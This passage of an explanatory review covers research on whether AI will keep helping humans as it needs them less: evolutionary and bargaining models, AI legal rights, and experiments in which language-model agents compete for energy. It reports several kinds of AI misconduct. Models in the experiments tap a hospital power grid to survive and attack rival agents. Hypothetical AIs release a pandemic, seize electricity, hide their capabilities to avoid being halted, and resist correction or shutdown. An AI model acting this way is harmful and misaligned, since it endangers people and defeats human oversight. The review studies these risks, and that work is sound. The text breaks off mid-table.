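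Whether the incentive returns depends on whether AI can keep growing without people. In two simulations, Lo and Zhao let self-directed copies multiply by 1.5 in each normal cycle, with shocks in 5 per cent of cycles. A population that could restore half of its copies by itself kept growing, and helping eventually ended for good. One that could restore only 3 in 10,000 grew too large for its human helpers during quiet periods, but shocks kept cutting it back, and helping returned each time. Growth dilutes the help of technicians who mend one server at a time, but not that of a software patch, which can repair every copy at once.

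The third threat is that people may stop judging which AI systems have been helpful, because judging takes effort. Lo and Zhao imagine two hereditary types of human, one that judges AI systems before restoring them and one that restores them at random. If everyone benefits equally from the help that AI provides, those who skip the judging leave more descendants, and judging dies out. If the judges keep some of the benefit to themselves, judging can last, but only if enough people already do it. With *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.10 and no self-restoration, more than 71 per cent of people would have to be judges for judging to last, even if they never made mistakes.

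Taken literally, this part of the model is implausible. People do not inherit a habit of auditing software, and a government can tax everyone to pay for inspectors, as many do for food safety. The temptation to free-ride is more realistic between companies or countries, each of which might prefer that another pay to evaluate a system they all use.

### When some help is too little

A lineage that helps people a little may still harm them on balance. In Lo and Zhao's model, the human population grows at a rate of its own, which AI raises or lowers. Helpful copies raise it and self-directed copies lower it, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If these effects have no upper limit, people keep growing in number only when the share of helpful copies exceeds:

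harm / (benefit + harm)

Here "harm" is the effect of a self-directed copy and "benefit" is the effect of a helpful one. If the harm is half as large as the benefit, at least a third of the copies must help. The best case in the table, a share of 0.20, would be enough only if the benefit were more than four times the harm. If too few copies help and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population in the model shrinks towards zero, even though selection still favours some helping.

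To see how often the favoured share would be high enough, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values. They assumed that AI could not restore itself and that people gave no rewards in normal cycles. Selection favoured some help in 7.9 per cent of the draws and enough help in 2.4 per cent. Making any one of four ranges more favourable, for instance by assuming that help takes fewer resources or is targeted more accurately, raised the share of draws with enough help to between 5.5 and 20.1 per cent. Making all four more favourable raised it to 99.7 per cent. These figures are not probabilities, because nobody has the data to say which values are realistic. Comparisons between them are more useful, and suggest that rewards matter a great deal. A reward of 20 per cent of normal earnings raised the original 2.4 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

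The two populations can also push each other up or down. More people can do more repairs, which gives AI more reason to help, which leads to more people. A fall in the human population sets off the same loop in reverse. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of AI that could partly restore itself. All the simulations had the same starting point and differed only in the random timing of shocks. In 52 per cent of them, helpfulness reached the level people needed within ten human generations. One run that went well had five shocks in the first human generation, while one that went badly had only one. The extra breakdowns slowed AI's growth and gave the human population time to build up its capacity for repair.

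A special case is AI that cannot restore itself at all. If it helps people too little, the human population falls. With fewer people to make repairs, each shock destroys more of the AI population. The AI's influence on people then weakens, and the human population recovers. Lo and Zhao prove that human numbers cannot fall to zero under these conditions, provided that AI's effect on human growth has an upper limit. In their simulation, people needed 32 per cent of AI copies to help but only 20 per cent did, and the two populations collapsed and recovered in turn.

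The share of helpful copies stays at 20 per cent throughout the simulation, so AI does not become kinder as people become scarce. People survive because AI declines along with them. A host species may survive a parasite that can live nowhere else for the same reason. The proof would still allow a disaster, such as a fall from eight billion people to eight thousand followed by a recovery. It also covers only AI that cannot restore itself.

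### Are AI lineages enough like living things?

The hedge can spread only if a lineage keeps the same policy long enough to benefit from it. At *p* = 0.02, a lineage would wait an average of 50 cycles, or 12 to 50 years, for a shock. An AI company probably wouldn't leave a model's behaviour unchanged for that long.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) examines an extreme version of this problem, in which AI systems design their own successors. A successor may have almost nothing in common with its parent, so Harris replaces the small random mutations of biology with a branching tree of programs in which no program recurs. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and the amount is that program's fitness. Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise over time and can fall to zero. Harris proves that fitness approaches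 the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program's chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself is above some fixed minimum. So Lo and Zhao's results are most plausible for lineages that pass on their policies fairly faithfully.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that when people choose which systems to copy, the process is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, and breeders can select for docility. Lo and Zhao accept that developers can establish alignment this way, but they worry about what happens after people lose control over which systems get copied. If helping lowers a lineage's growth by 0.05 per cycle, people restore copies whether or not they help, and a human generation spans 50 cycles, then the size of a fully helpful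 lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value within that generation.

The decline can be much slower where people still target their help and many lineages differ only slightly. In these simulations, an average of at least 87 per cent of copies still helped during the first human generation after control ended. The share typically took 12 to 45 human generations to settle near its long-run level of between 20 and 48 per cent. A cooperative disposition could therefore last for centuries after the incentive that produced it had gone.

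Learning could shorten that time. Lo and Zhao show that a population whose members pass on what they learn can adapt faster than one that relies on selection alone, if they learn well enough. Brennan and colleagues find that an idealised agent with more experience of human approval needs proportionally more training on tasks alone before its habits of good conduct reverse. But it may begin to break rules well before then, and an agent with limited memory changes sooner.

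The assumption that copies act independently is harder to defend. The model requires a fifth of a lineage to help while the rest do not, but copies with the same weights often behave alike, as the Gemini players did when each paid exactly its share in the disaster game. Lo and Zhao also show that if all copies in a lineage do the same thing in each cycle, the lineage can't spread its risk, so selection favours either full helpfulness or none. At *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, selection favours full helpfulness in a lineage that can't restore itself only if targeting is at least 99.4 per cent accurate. With perfect targeting, *h* must be below about 0.006, compared with 0.20 for independent copies.

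Real systems probably fall between these extremes, since customers give copies of one model very different work. But the population model requires copies to be similar enough to fail together and different enough to act separately, and shared weights make the first more likely and the second less likely. People would also find it hard to rescue only the copies that had helped, because reloading a model's weights brings back the same model whatever each copy did before the crash. They might do better to choose between lineages and restore the models with the best records first.

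Lo and Zhao point out that the favoured share also depends on the length of a cycle. If developers halve the cycle, the chance of a shock in any one cycle also falls by about half. If helping still takes a tenth of each cycle's resources, the best-case share falls from 0.20 to 0.10, even though shocks are just as common each year. This is another reason not to read the thresholds as forecasts.

The conclusion about human extinction depends most on the assumption that self-directed copies reduce human population growth. Lo and Zhao assume this harm rather than deriving it from anything AI does. Copies usually earn money by providing something customers want, so some self-directed copies might be harmless or even useful. If the harm were zero, people would not need any copies to make a special sacrifice for them. The harm would be larger if AI took people's land and water, but its size would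 then depend on how much of each there was. The equation also measures only how many people there are, not how they live, so Butler's well-kept human livestock would count as a success.

### Chakraborty's conditional mutualism

In April 2026, Chakraborty's *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* had offered a more hopeful model of mutual dependence. It starts from people's reliance on AI for prediction, memory and physical help, and AI's reliance on people for energy, maintenance, data and legal permission. The theory scores each pair of human and AI by how well each supplies what the other needs. Under certain conditions, a better match leaves both better off. Chakraborty calls this relationship "conditional mutualism under governance".

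In the simulations, moderate governance led to a coexistence score of 0.991. Without governance, AI came to dominate and the score was 0.320. Excessive governance prevented domination but held back useful AI, and the score was 0.352. Chakraborty also varied how developed AI and governance were at the start. Of these starting points, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI, and 7 per cent to a state in which neither side gained much. Domination was most common when AI started highly developed. Chakraborty acknowledges that the simulations test the theory's internal consistency and do not measure any real society.

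In both models, coexistence depends on certain conditions, but Chakraborty assumes much of what Lo and Zhao try to explain. Chakraborty's equations move society towards a higher overall score for safety, mutual benefit and low conflict, so a lineage cannot gain by letting its rivals do the helping. They also count one-sided need as partial partnership, so the matching score could be as high as one half even if people needed AI but AI needed nothing from people. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage that neither needs human repair nor receives human rewards gains no reproductive advantage from helping.

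## A bargaining model of humans and AI that no longer needs them

The AI systems in Lo and Zhao's model do not plan, but an AI that could plan might bargain with people, offering its work in return for theirs. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models what people would get from such a bargain as the AI became more capable and needed them less. Mohseni is responding to a common hope that people and AI will need each other, and that this will keep the relationship good for people whatever the AI wants.

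### Disagreement points

A bargainer's disagreement point is what it gets if the two sides fail to agree. Suppose two people can share €100 if they agree on how to split it. If they don't agree, the first gets €40 and the second gets nothing. If they bargain equally well, they will split the extra €60 evenly, so the first gets €70 and the second gets €30. The person with the better fallback gets more, even though the deal requires both people to agree.

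At the disagreement point, one side can also be worse off than if the two had never met. Suppose a shopkeeper earns €100 a day until a gang arrives and demands money. If he refuses, the gang breaks his windows and he earns €50. He pays €30 and keeps €70, which both sides prefer to a fight, but he is €30 a day poorer than before the gang came. Mohseni therefore compares people's share of a bargain with what they had before AI, and calls the relationship mutualism only if they end up better off.

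In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Before AI, humans had all of it. AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so people can be as well off as before with less. If humans get a share *x*, their payoff is:

1 − *e*^(−*sx*)

Here *s* is how productive the resources are for people, and it equals 1 before AI. The payoff rises with *x* but levels off, because each extra bit of land or energy adds less than the last. Before AI, people with the whole unit get a payoff of about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people need a share of only 0.25 to be as well off as before.

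The AI uses the remaining resources to pursue its own goal. Its capability, *κ*, is how much it achieves per unit of resources when people cooperate. Its independence, *θ*, is the fraction of that productivity it would keep without them, from 0 for complete dependence to 1 for complete independence. This measures self-sufficiency by how much the AI can produce, not only by whether it can survive. Its care, *α*, is the weight, from 0 to 1, that it gives to the human payoff rather than its own goal, and is the model's measure of alignment.

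### What an AI without care would pay

An AI with no care gives people resources only to keep their cooperation. If it took everything and worked alone, it would produce *κθ*. If it gave people a share *x* and they cooperated, it would produce *κ*(1 − *x*). It prefers cooperation only if:

*x* < 1 − *θ*

So the AI will give people at most what their cooperation adds. At an independence of 0.6, the AI in the example would give up to 0.4. People need 0.25, so any share between 0.25 and 0.4 leaves both sides better off. Exchange stops being enough once independence reaches 0.75. At 0.8, the AI would give at most 0.2, which leaves people with a payoff of 0.55 instead of the 0.63 they had before.

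Capability has no effect on this limit. An AI that is a thousand times more capable gains a thousand times more both from cooperating with humans and from working alone. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will be more independent, but this doesn't follow from the model. Lee, who doubts that robots will soon have hands as good as ours, could accept every equation and still expect people to keep their leverage for decades.

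When the AI's independence is below 0.75, a good bargain is possible but not certain. Suppose a twentieth of the resources is enough to keep people working, and a breakdown in bargaining would take away half of what they had before AI. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it was more patient or acted faster, would offer them just under a tenth of the resources. They would accept, and end up with half their old payoff, because refusing would leave them no better off. This is true even at an independence of zero, when the AI can achieve nothing without them. Like the shopkeeper, they are essential to the other side's income but have more to fear from a breakdown.

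Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. In 62 per cent of them, some division of resources would have left both people and an uncaring AI better off, but bargaining led to such a division in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities, but they suggest that an AI could need people and still not treat them well.

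People could also gain leverage by threatening to damage the AI's work if bargaining fails. The most the AI would concede then rises by the fraction of its potential output that they could destroy. If the AI were fully independent, people in the example would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of that output. If it then became ten times as capable and people could do no more damage than before, a threat to a quarter of its output would shrink to a threat to a fortieth. Mohseni does not count a relationship that relies only on threats as mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist. Kennedy's superpowers were in a similar position, since each owed some of its safety to being able to destroy the other.

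### How much care would be enough

Once the AI is fully independent, only care or a threat can keep people as well off as before. To leave people the share they need, *x_h*, the AI gives up *κx_h* of its own output. In return, the human payoff rises from nothing to its old level, *b_H*. The AI weighs the loss by 1 − *α* and the gain by *α*, so its care must exceed:

*κx_h* / (*κx_h* + *b_H*)

In the example, *x_h* is 0.25 and *b_H* is 0.63. At a capability of 10, the AI's care must be at least 2.5/(2.5 + 0.63), or about 0.80. At a capability of 100, its care must be at least 25/(25 + 0.63), or about 0.98. These minimums hold however the two sides bargain. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it needs slightly more care, about 0.87 at a capability of 10 and 0.99 at a capability of 100.

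The care figure of 0.80 depends on the units Mohseni uses for the two payoffs, and nobody knows how to compare a unit of human welfare with a unit of whatever an AI might want. The figure therefore does not mean that an AI is four-fifths of the way to being safe. The trend is more meaningful, because the minimum care approaches 1 as capability grows, whatever the units.

This trend holds only if more resources always help the AI achieve its goal. An AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible can always use another power station, and a more capable one can find more primes with it. But an AI that wants to run one observatory well may soon have all the resources it can use. The table applies the formula to the same example under three assumptions.

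| Capability | Insatiable goal, people four times as productive as before AI | Insatiable goal, people's productivity rises in step with capability | Goal whose value does not grow with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The third column addresses the objection that a rich enough economy could support people with few resources. At a capability of 1,000, people in that column are 400 times as productive as before AI, so they need only a 400th of the resources. The care they require from the AI then stops rising. But an independent AI that didn't care about people at all would still have no reason to leave them even that much. Mohseni also doubts that human needs could keep shrinking so fast, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far.

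Nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will have insatiable goals. Mohseni appeals to the argument that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. This supports only part of the premise, which also requires that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI, relative to their value to people, as it becomes more capable. Without the premise, an independent AI would still need to care about people to some degree, but its care wouldn't have to be nearly perfect.

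### Suppliers who can be undercut

So far, the model has treated humanity as one bargainer. Suppose instead that an AI cannot run without technicians, and any of ten towns could supply them. Their work is worth €1,000 to the AI. Each town needs €100 to be as well off as before AI, but would have only €60 without the contract. A town that asks for €100 loses the contract to one that asks for €90, and the towns keep underbidding each other until the price falls to €60. The winning town ends up worse off than before AI, even though the AI cannot run without its technicians.

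Mohseni proves that this happens no matter how much the AI depends on what the towns supply. A supplier is protected when nobody else can offer the same thing for less. Similarly, in Barclay's model, a partner who was easy to replace was hardly worth saving. The ten towns could protect themselves by bargaining together, as workers do in a union, but each would then be tempted to make a separate deal.

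Competition between AI systems would help people, because rival buyers would bid up the price. But no AI would pay more than 1 − *θ*, so the price would still fall to zero as independence approaches 1. Many copies of one model, or several models from one company, might also bargain as a single buyer.

Some people propose governing AI by controlling the supply of chips. In Mohseni's model, this preserves leverage only for whoever controls the chips. In one calculation, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI needs. The elite stays as well off as before AI up to an AI independence of 0.92, even with no care from the AI. The other 95 per cent need a care of 0.81 to stay as well off when independence is only 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that they have less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more if bargaining broke down. If they matched the elite on both,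 they would need no care at an independence of 0.5. Competition between suppliers is one reason to expect most people to have less power, but the size of the gap is an assumption.

### Comparative advantage, chips and electricity

People can sometimes sell their work to someone who could do it better. Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, uses this to argue that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at every task. In one of his examples, an AI can use a unit of computing to handle a medical appointment worth $1,000 or to do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. With one unit of computing and one doctor, the best arrangement is for the AI to do the engineering and the doctor to see the patient, for a total of $2,200. If the AI saw the patient, the total would be $1,000 plus whatever the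 doctor could earn at something else.

The doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning that she gives up less than the AI does by spending an hour on it. Smith argues that making AI cheaper or more plentiful does not remove this advantage, because a richer society will find more valuable things for the AI to do. His argument depends on computing power being limited and on people not running on it.

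Smith treats energy as an important exception because people need it too. If companies could always turn more energy into more computing, they might bid up the price of energy until many people couldn't afford food. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because governments would probably step in. He also notes that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must limit the supply of chips. When he republished the essay two years later, he gave this danger more weight and favoured laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

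*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies the same distinction to an AI with its own goals. Suppose it wants to find prime numbers and is short of chips. Steering repair robots would take computing time away from that search, so it may prefer to hire people to look after its servers and pay them in electricity or vaccine formulas, which it can spare. If it is short of electricity instead, people are a burden, because they use energy and do the work less efficiently. It would then have an incentive to seize the power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

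This is nearly the reverse of the idea that AI would cooperate better if it needed what we need. People can be useful to an AI that is short of chips because they don't need any themselves, but they compete with it for electricity because both need it. Chips and electricity are both scarce now, so we can't tell from today's shortages which case will apply.

Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that it ensures neither enough jobs nor wages above any given level. In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage means that people add something, so independence is below 1. At an independence of 0.95, the AI in the example would pay people at most 0.05, a fifth of what they need.

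However, Mohseni's model has only one kind of resource, so the AI gives up whatever people keep. If an AI lacked only chips, people could keep their farms and the AI would lose nothing. The model can represent this only as a case where people lose nothing when bargaining fails.

### Would an AI that doesn't need people leave them alone?

Matthew Barnett (2024), in a discussion of his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that AIs will have less reason to harm people as people lose influence, even though harming them will become easier. Hunter-gatherers rarely interfere with other people's plans today, but if they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them. Likewise, an AI that depends on people has a reason to influence or control them, but it loses that reason once they no longer affect its plans.

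Mohseni accepts that people would be no worse off than before AI if it could get what it wanted without taking anything they had. That would end mutualism but not necessarily human welfare. But people could lose a great deal without being attacked if AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. Many hunter-gatherers lost their land to farmers and ranchers who wanted it and did not regard them as a threat. So Barnett's argument is weaker the more AI and people need the same things.

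Barnett recognises that people destroy the habitats of wild animals without wishing them harm. He gives three reasons to expect AI to treat us better than that:

- People can negotiate, trade and keep agreements, so AI systems could include them in their institutions more easily than we can include animals.
- AI systems may adopt norms that protect less capable agents, because more advanced systems may one day overtake them too.
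- People may enhance their own abilities, or even upload their minds to computers, and so keep up with AI.

Negotiating doesn't help people much if they have little to offer. The norm against harming weaker agents is more promising, because it would give an AI a stake in a rule that protects people even if it didn't need them. But the AI would have to expect to survive after newer systems overtook it, and to believe that they would honour the rule. The third reason might save some people by making them more like machines, but it wouldn't help the rest.

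In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes objected that AI systems might profit from a pandemic because they don't get sick. He imagines an AI that could expect to double its wealth if its human partners died, because they are managing their part of a contract badly. It might secretly release a disease even with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. Barnett replied that in the near future a pandemic would cause a recession and provoke the survivors to retaliate, and that later on people would matter too little for the AI to bother. Byrnes's example shows what people lose when another party isn't exposed to the same dangers. A person who released a deadly virus would risk catching it, whereas only the threat of punishment might deter the AI.

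People may want not only to be left alone by an AI but also to be able to correct it or switch it off. Even an AI with a modest goal has some reason to resist this. Mohseni shows that in this case people need the AI to care about them to some degree, even if its goals are not insatiable.

### Law in place of need

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson argues that people could live comfortably on what they own if robots kept the peace with them through the same law they used among themselves. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he adds that a group that helps rob another has reason to fear being next. People with many ties to the rest of society would also hear early of a plan to rob them,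 and could retaliate or suggest other victims.

Real retirees have further protection, because younger people love some of them and expect to grow old themselves. AI systems might also distinguish clearly between people and other AI systems. Neighbours who would never steal from one another still clear land where deer live, without worrying that they will be next. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, begins with the premise that a creature able to take people's property would do so if the net gain from stealing it exceeded the value of anything people might produce with it. The writer had nevertheless become somewhat more hopeful about law.

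Salib and Goldstein want to create a legal basis for trade before AI becomes that powerful. Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals conflict with its owner's, it can expect the owner to shut it down or retrain it, so it has little to lose by fighting back. People know this, so they have a reason to attack first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means attacking.

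Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their belongings. These rights would make many small bargains possible. A treaty between humanity and AI would not solve the problem, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue. Each small bargain benefits both sides, and the prospect of many more gives both a reason to keep the peace. In an illustrative example, the two sides' combined payoff is at most 6,000 without contracts, and repeated trade raises it to 10,000. Property also gives an AI something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, since each of these could make people less safe.

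They support the idea with evidence from human groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The randomisation makes this good evidence that a financial stake can change political behaviour. But the trial involved people who shared a region and had much to gain from peace, so we can learn little from it about a party that has nothing more to gain from the other.

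Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this limit. They set aside AI systems powerful enough to reliably overcome humanity, and they say these rights would do little good if people no longer had a comparative advantage. Even while people still had that advantage, each side might attack because it expected the other to, although both would do better by trading.

Mohseni adds that a law still needs someone to enforce it. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. If the AI's design makes it obey the law, its makers have solved much of the alignment problem. In the discussion with Barnett, Byrnes similarly argued that human law works largely because nearly everyone, including most police officers and judges, wants to follow social norms. He estimated that about 1 per cent of people don't care about norms, and argued that nobody should expect the same institutions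 to work if 99 per cent didn't.

Timing is also a problem. An AI could promise now to keep supporting people after it no longer needed them, but by then it might be strong enough to break the promise. People might therefore halt its development even when going ahead on fair terms would have benefited both sides. In one of Mohseni's examples, this happens in 65 per cent of the possible later situations if the AI has no care, and in 86 per cent if its care is 0.8. The figure is higher for the more caring AI because it has already made people better off, so they have more to lose. The problem disappears only when care reaches about 0.995.

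Mohseni advises people to secure binding commitments while they can still halt development. To know when to halt, they would also have to know how capable the AI is. A capable AI that expects people to stop it has a reason to hide its abilities, even if it means well.

### Working horses and oil states

Horses are the best-known case of workers whose employers stopped needing them. Mohseni cites a count by Emily Kilby (2007) showing that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Smith explains that horses lost out because they needed city land for stables and people to look after them, and both became more valuable for other purposes. Food was not the cause, since calories became cheaper. People now keep far fewer horses, largely for entertainment. The model would predict this, because owners who no longer needed horses for work kept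 only those they wanted for other reasons.

Horses are weak evidence of what would happen to people, though, because they had no property, votes or unions, and their owners controlled their breeding. Their decline shows that past usefulness does little to protect a party with no other protection, much as mitochondria were no longer safe in a cell that had found substitutes for them. We can't tell from it whether law or political power would have made a difference.

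Governments funded by oil are a closer comparison. A government that relies on taxes needs its citizens to work and pay, which gives them some leverage over it. Oil money reduces that need. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money let their governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces.

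Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways besides oil, so they tracked countries over long periods as their reliance on oil and minerals changed. They concluded that this reliance did not promote dictatorship in the long run and may even have done the opposite. In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income that had gone largely to foreign companies. This timing fits the idea that rulers become less accountable when they gain an income that doesn't depend on their citizens. Still, oil states are uncertain support for the model, because researchers disagree about the effect of oil and because Norway remained a democracy after it found oil.

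Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine used this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that if AI replaces human work, governments and companies will have less reason to invest in people, as is already the case in some oil states. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they rely on human labour and thought, and that this could change as AI takes over more of both.

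Neither argument requires an AI that wants anything for itself. Mohseni's model can also cover an AI without wants if the second bargainer is the group of people who control it, and *α* is how much they care about everyone else. This group would be more independent than any oil-funded ruler has been. Such a ruler still needs soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or carry out an order. If AI did those jobs too, the ruler would no longer need their consent.

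## Language models in simulated struggles for energy

Mohseni uses a model to calculate what a self-interested AI would gain by cooperating. Other researchers have tested how language models behave when they need a resource. In these experiments, each model controls an agent in a simulated world, and all the agents need the same resource (energy, power or food). An agent that runs short drops out of the simulation, whereas players in Milinski's disaster game could lose only their savings.

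### One need, two goals

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, gave five small language models a reserve of energy that shrank whenever they wrote anything. An agent pays for every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step:

*C* = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*

Here *C* is the energy used, *T* is the number of tokens, and *S* is the model's size, from 4 for the three smallest models to 9 for the largest. A 2,000-token answer uses 60 units of energy for each of the three smallest models and 90 for the largest.

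Each round represents a day. The agents first recommend actions to one another, which also uses tokens. Then each agent attempts a multiple-choice question, donates energy or stays idle. A correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on the question's difficulty, and agents that solve the same question split the reward. An agent shuts down when its energy reaches zero, and only a donation can restart it.

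In the prompts, Hansen and colleagues told every agent that its main aim was to survive. They also told each agent to maximise its own energy in one condition, and the agents' combined energy in the other. They ran each condition five times, with up to 30 rounds per run.

| Model | Average rounds active, own-energy goal | Average rounds active, group goal | Share of actions spent donating, group goal |
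|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

With the own-energy goal, no agent ever donated. With the group goal, four of the five did, and almost everything they gave went to the two larger models, which ran out of energy fastest, mainly because they wrote so much. Donating hurt some of the donors. Gemma never shut down with the own-energy goal, but it did in two of the five runs with the group goal. A Maasai herder also gives to a partner in need, but only if his own herd will stay large enough to live on.

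The donations did little for the group. The five agents were active for an average total of about 112 out of a possible 150 rounds with the group goal, and 109 with the selfish one. A donation moves energy between agents without adding any, so it can raise the group's total only if the recipient then earns more than it spends. With the selfish goal, the two larger models earned 55 and 38 units for every 100 they spent. An agent that only wanted the highest total would probably have left them switched off. The donors seem to have acted on a rough idea of how a cooperative group behaves, and the emphasis on survival in their prompts may have encouraged them.

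In another version, Hansen and colleagues lowered the energy used per token to the same amount for every model. No agent shut down, and none donated under either goal. As in osotua, giving depended on need. But this doesn't show that the agents cared about one another, because an agent that only wanted to raise the total would also have had no reason to give energy to an active partner.

Making energy harder to earn did not make the agents fight over it. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of questions, the three small models still stayed active throughout under the selfish goal. In a separate test, agents could spend 10 units of energy to sabotage a question so that nobody could earn from it. Only one agent did this, four times, and only with the selfish goal. But sabotage also used up the agent's turn, so this was a weak test of hostility. Selfish agents did more often recommend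 the same question to several others, who would then have to split the reward.

With only five runs per condition, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The change from no donations to dozens is more convincing, though other models or other wording might produce a different result.

### Power from the hospitals

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave agents a way to get power that harms people. Their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, puts four copies of one model in a shared building for 13 turns. Each agent uses one unit of power a turn and needs 12.5 to last until the end. In the scarce version, each agent starts with 10 units and a shared battery holds another 10, so all four survive if each takes 2.5. An agent can also tap a forbidden grid for 10 units at a time. The prompt includes a warning that this grid powers hospitals and homes, and that using it harms people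 directly.

Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models in 570 runs, including variants of the experiment. They describe three overlapping patterns. Ethical models almost never tapped the grid, exploitative models tapped it constantly, and context-dependent models changed their behaviour depending on how much power was available. The table gives results for eight of the models.

| Model | Grid taps per run, plentiful power | Grid taps per run, scarce power | Agents surviving, scarce power |
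|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |

Scarcity made some models behave worse, but it can't explain most of the grid tapping. In the plentiful version, each agent starts with 30 units, more than twice what it needs, but o4-mini's agents tapped the grid about 27 times a run. In another version, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent described its 16 units as "dangerously low" when it needed energy for at most nine more turns.

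Agents could also transfer power to one another, but few did. In the scarce version, eight of the 11 models never made a transfer, and GPT-4o-mini, which made the most, averaged 1.6 a run. If two agents each took the maximum of 5 units, they emptied the battery and each had 2.5 units more than it needed, while the other two were each 2.5 units short. Because agents rarely shared this surplus, the models that spared the hospitals lost about half of their own agents.

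The design may also have discouraged sharing. Two agents had to travel to the same table before one could give the other anything, and the prompt warned against long negotiations. The four copies also started with equal power and used it at the same rate, so they tended to run short at the same time. In the Energy Society, by contrast, some models ran out long before others, so some agents needed help while others were able to give it.

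Mohammadi and Yavari then simulated guilt in two of the models that had tapped the grid most. A score named after the hormone cortisol jumps when an agent taps the grid, then fades over later turns. While the score is high, the prompt includes a statement that the agent feels guilty and wants to put things right. A second score works the same way for satisfaction after the agent shares power or meets other agents. When power was scarce, using both scores cut the average number of taps from 36.0 to 8.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 31.3 to 6.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Adding a record of past guilt lowered the averages further, to 5.7 and 3.9.

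Mohammadi and Yavari report that prosocial behaviour rose by as much as 1,000 per cent, but most of this was messages and invitations. With scarce power, transfers rose from zero to only 2.3 a run for Gemini and 0.6 for Qwen. Stating in the starting prompt that an agent would feel guilty after using the grid was simpler than the guilt score and worked about as well in most cases. Across two models and three levels of supply, it was clearly less effective only for Qwen with scarce power, where the agents tapped the grid 20.8 times. Some agents given this instruction planned to use the grid first and atone later. The guilt score, too, affected the agents only through sentences in their prompts, unlike training an agent to regulate an internal state.

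### When the struggle is only a game

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid, for language model agents. The prompt gave the agents only the rules, without telling them to survive. Moving uses energy, an agent dies when it runs out, and it can share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared it without being told to.

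In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and no other energy was available. Masumori and Ikegami ran it with the usual prompt and again with one added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. Five of the eight models reacted as follows.

| Model | Attacked, usual prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, usual prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
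|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
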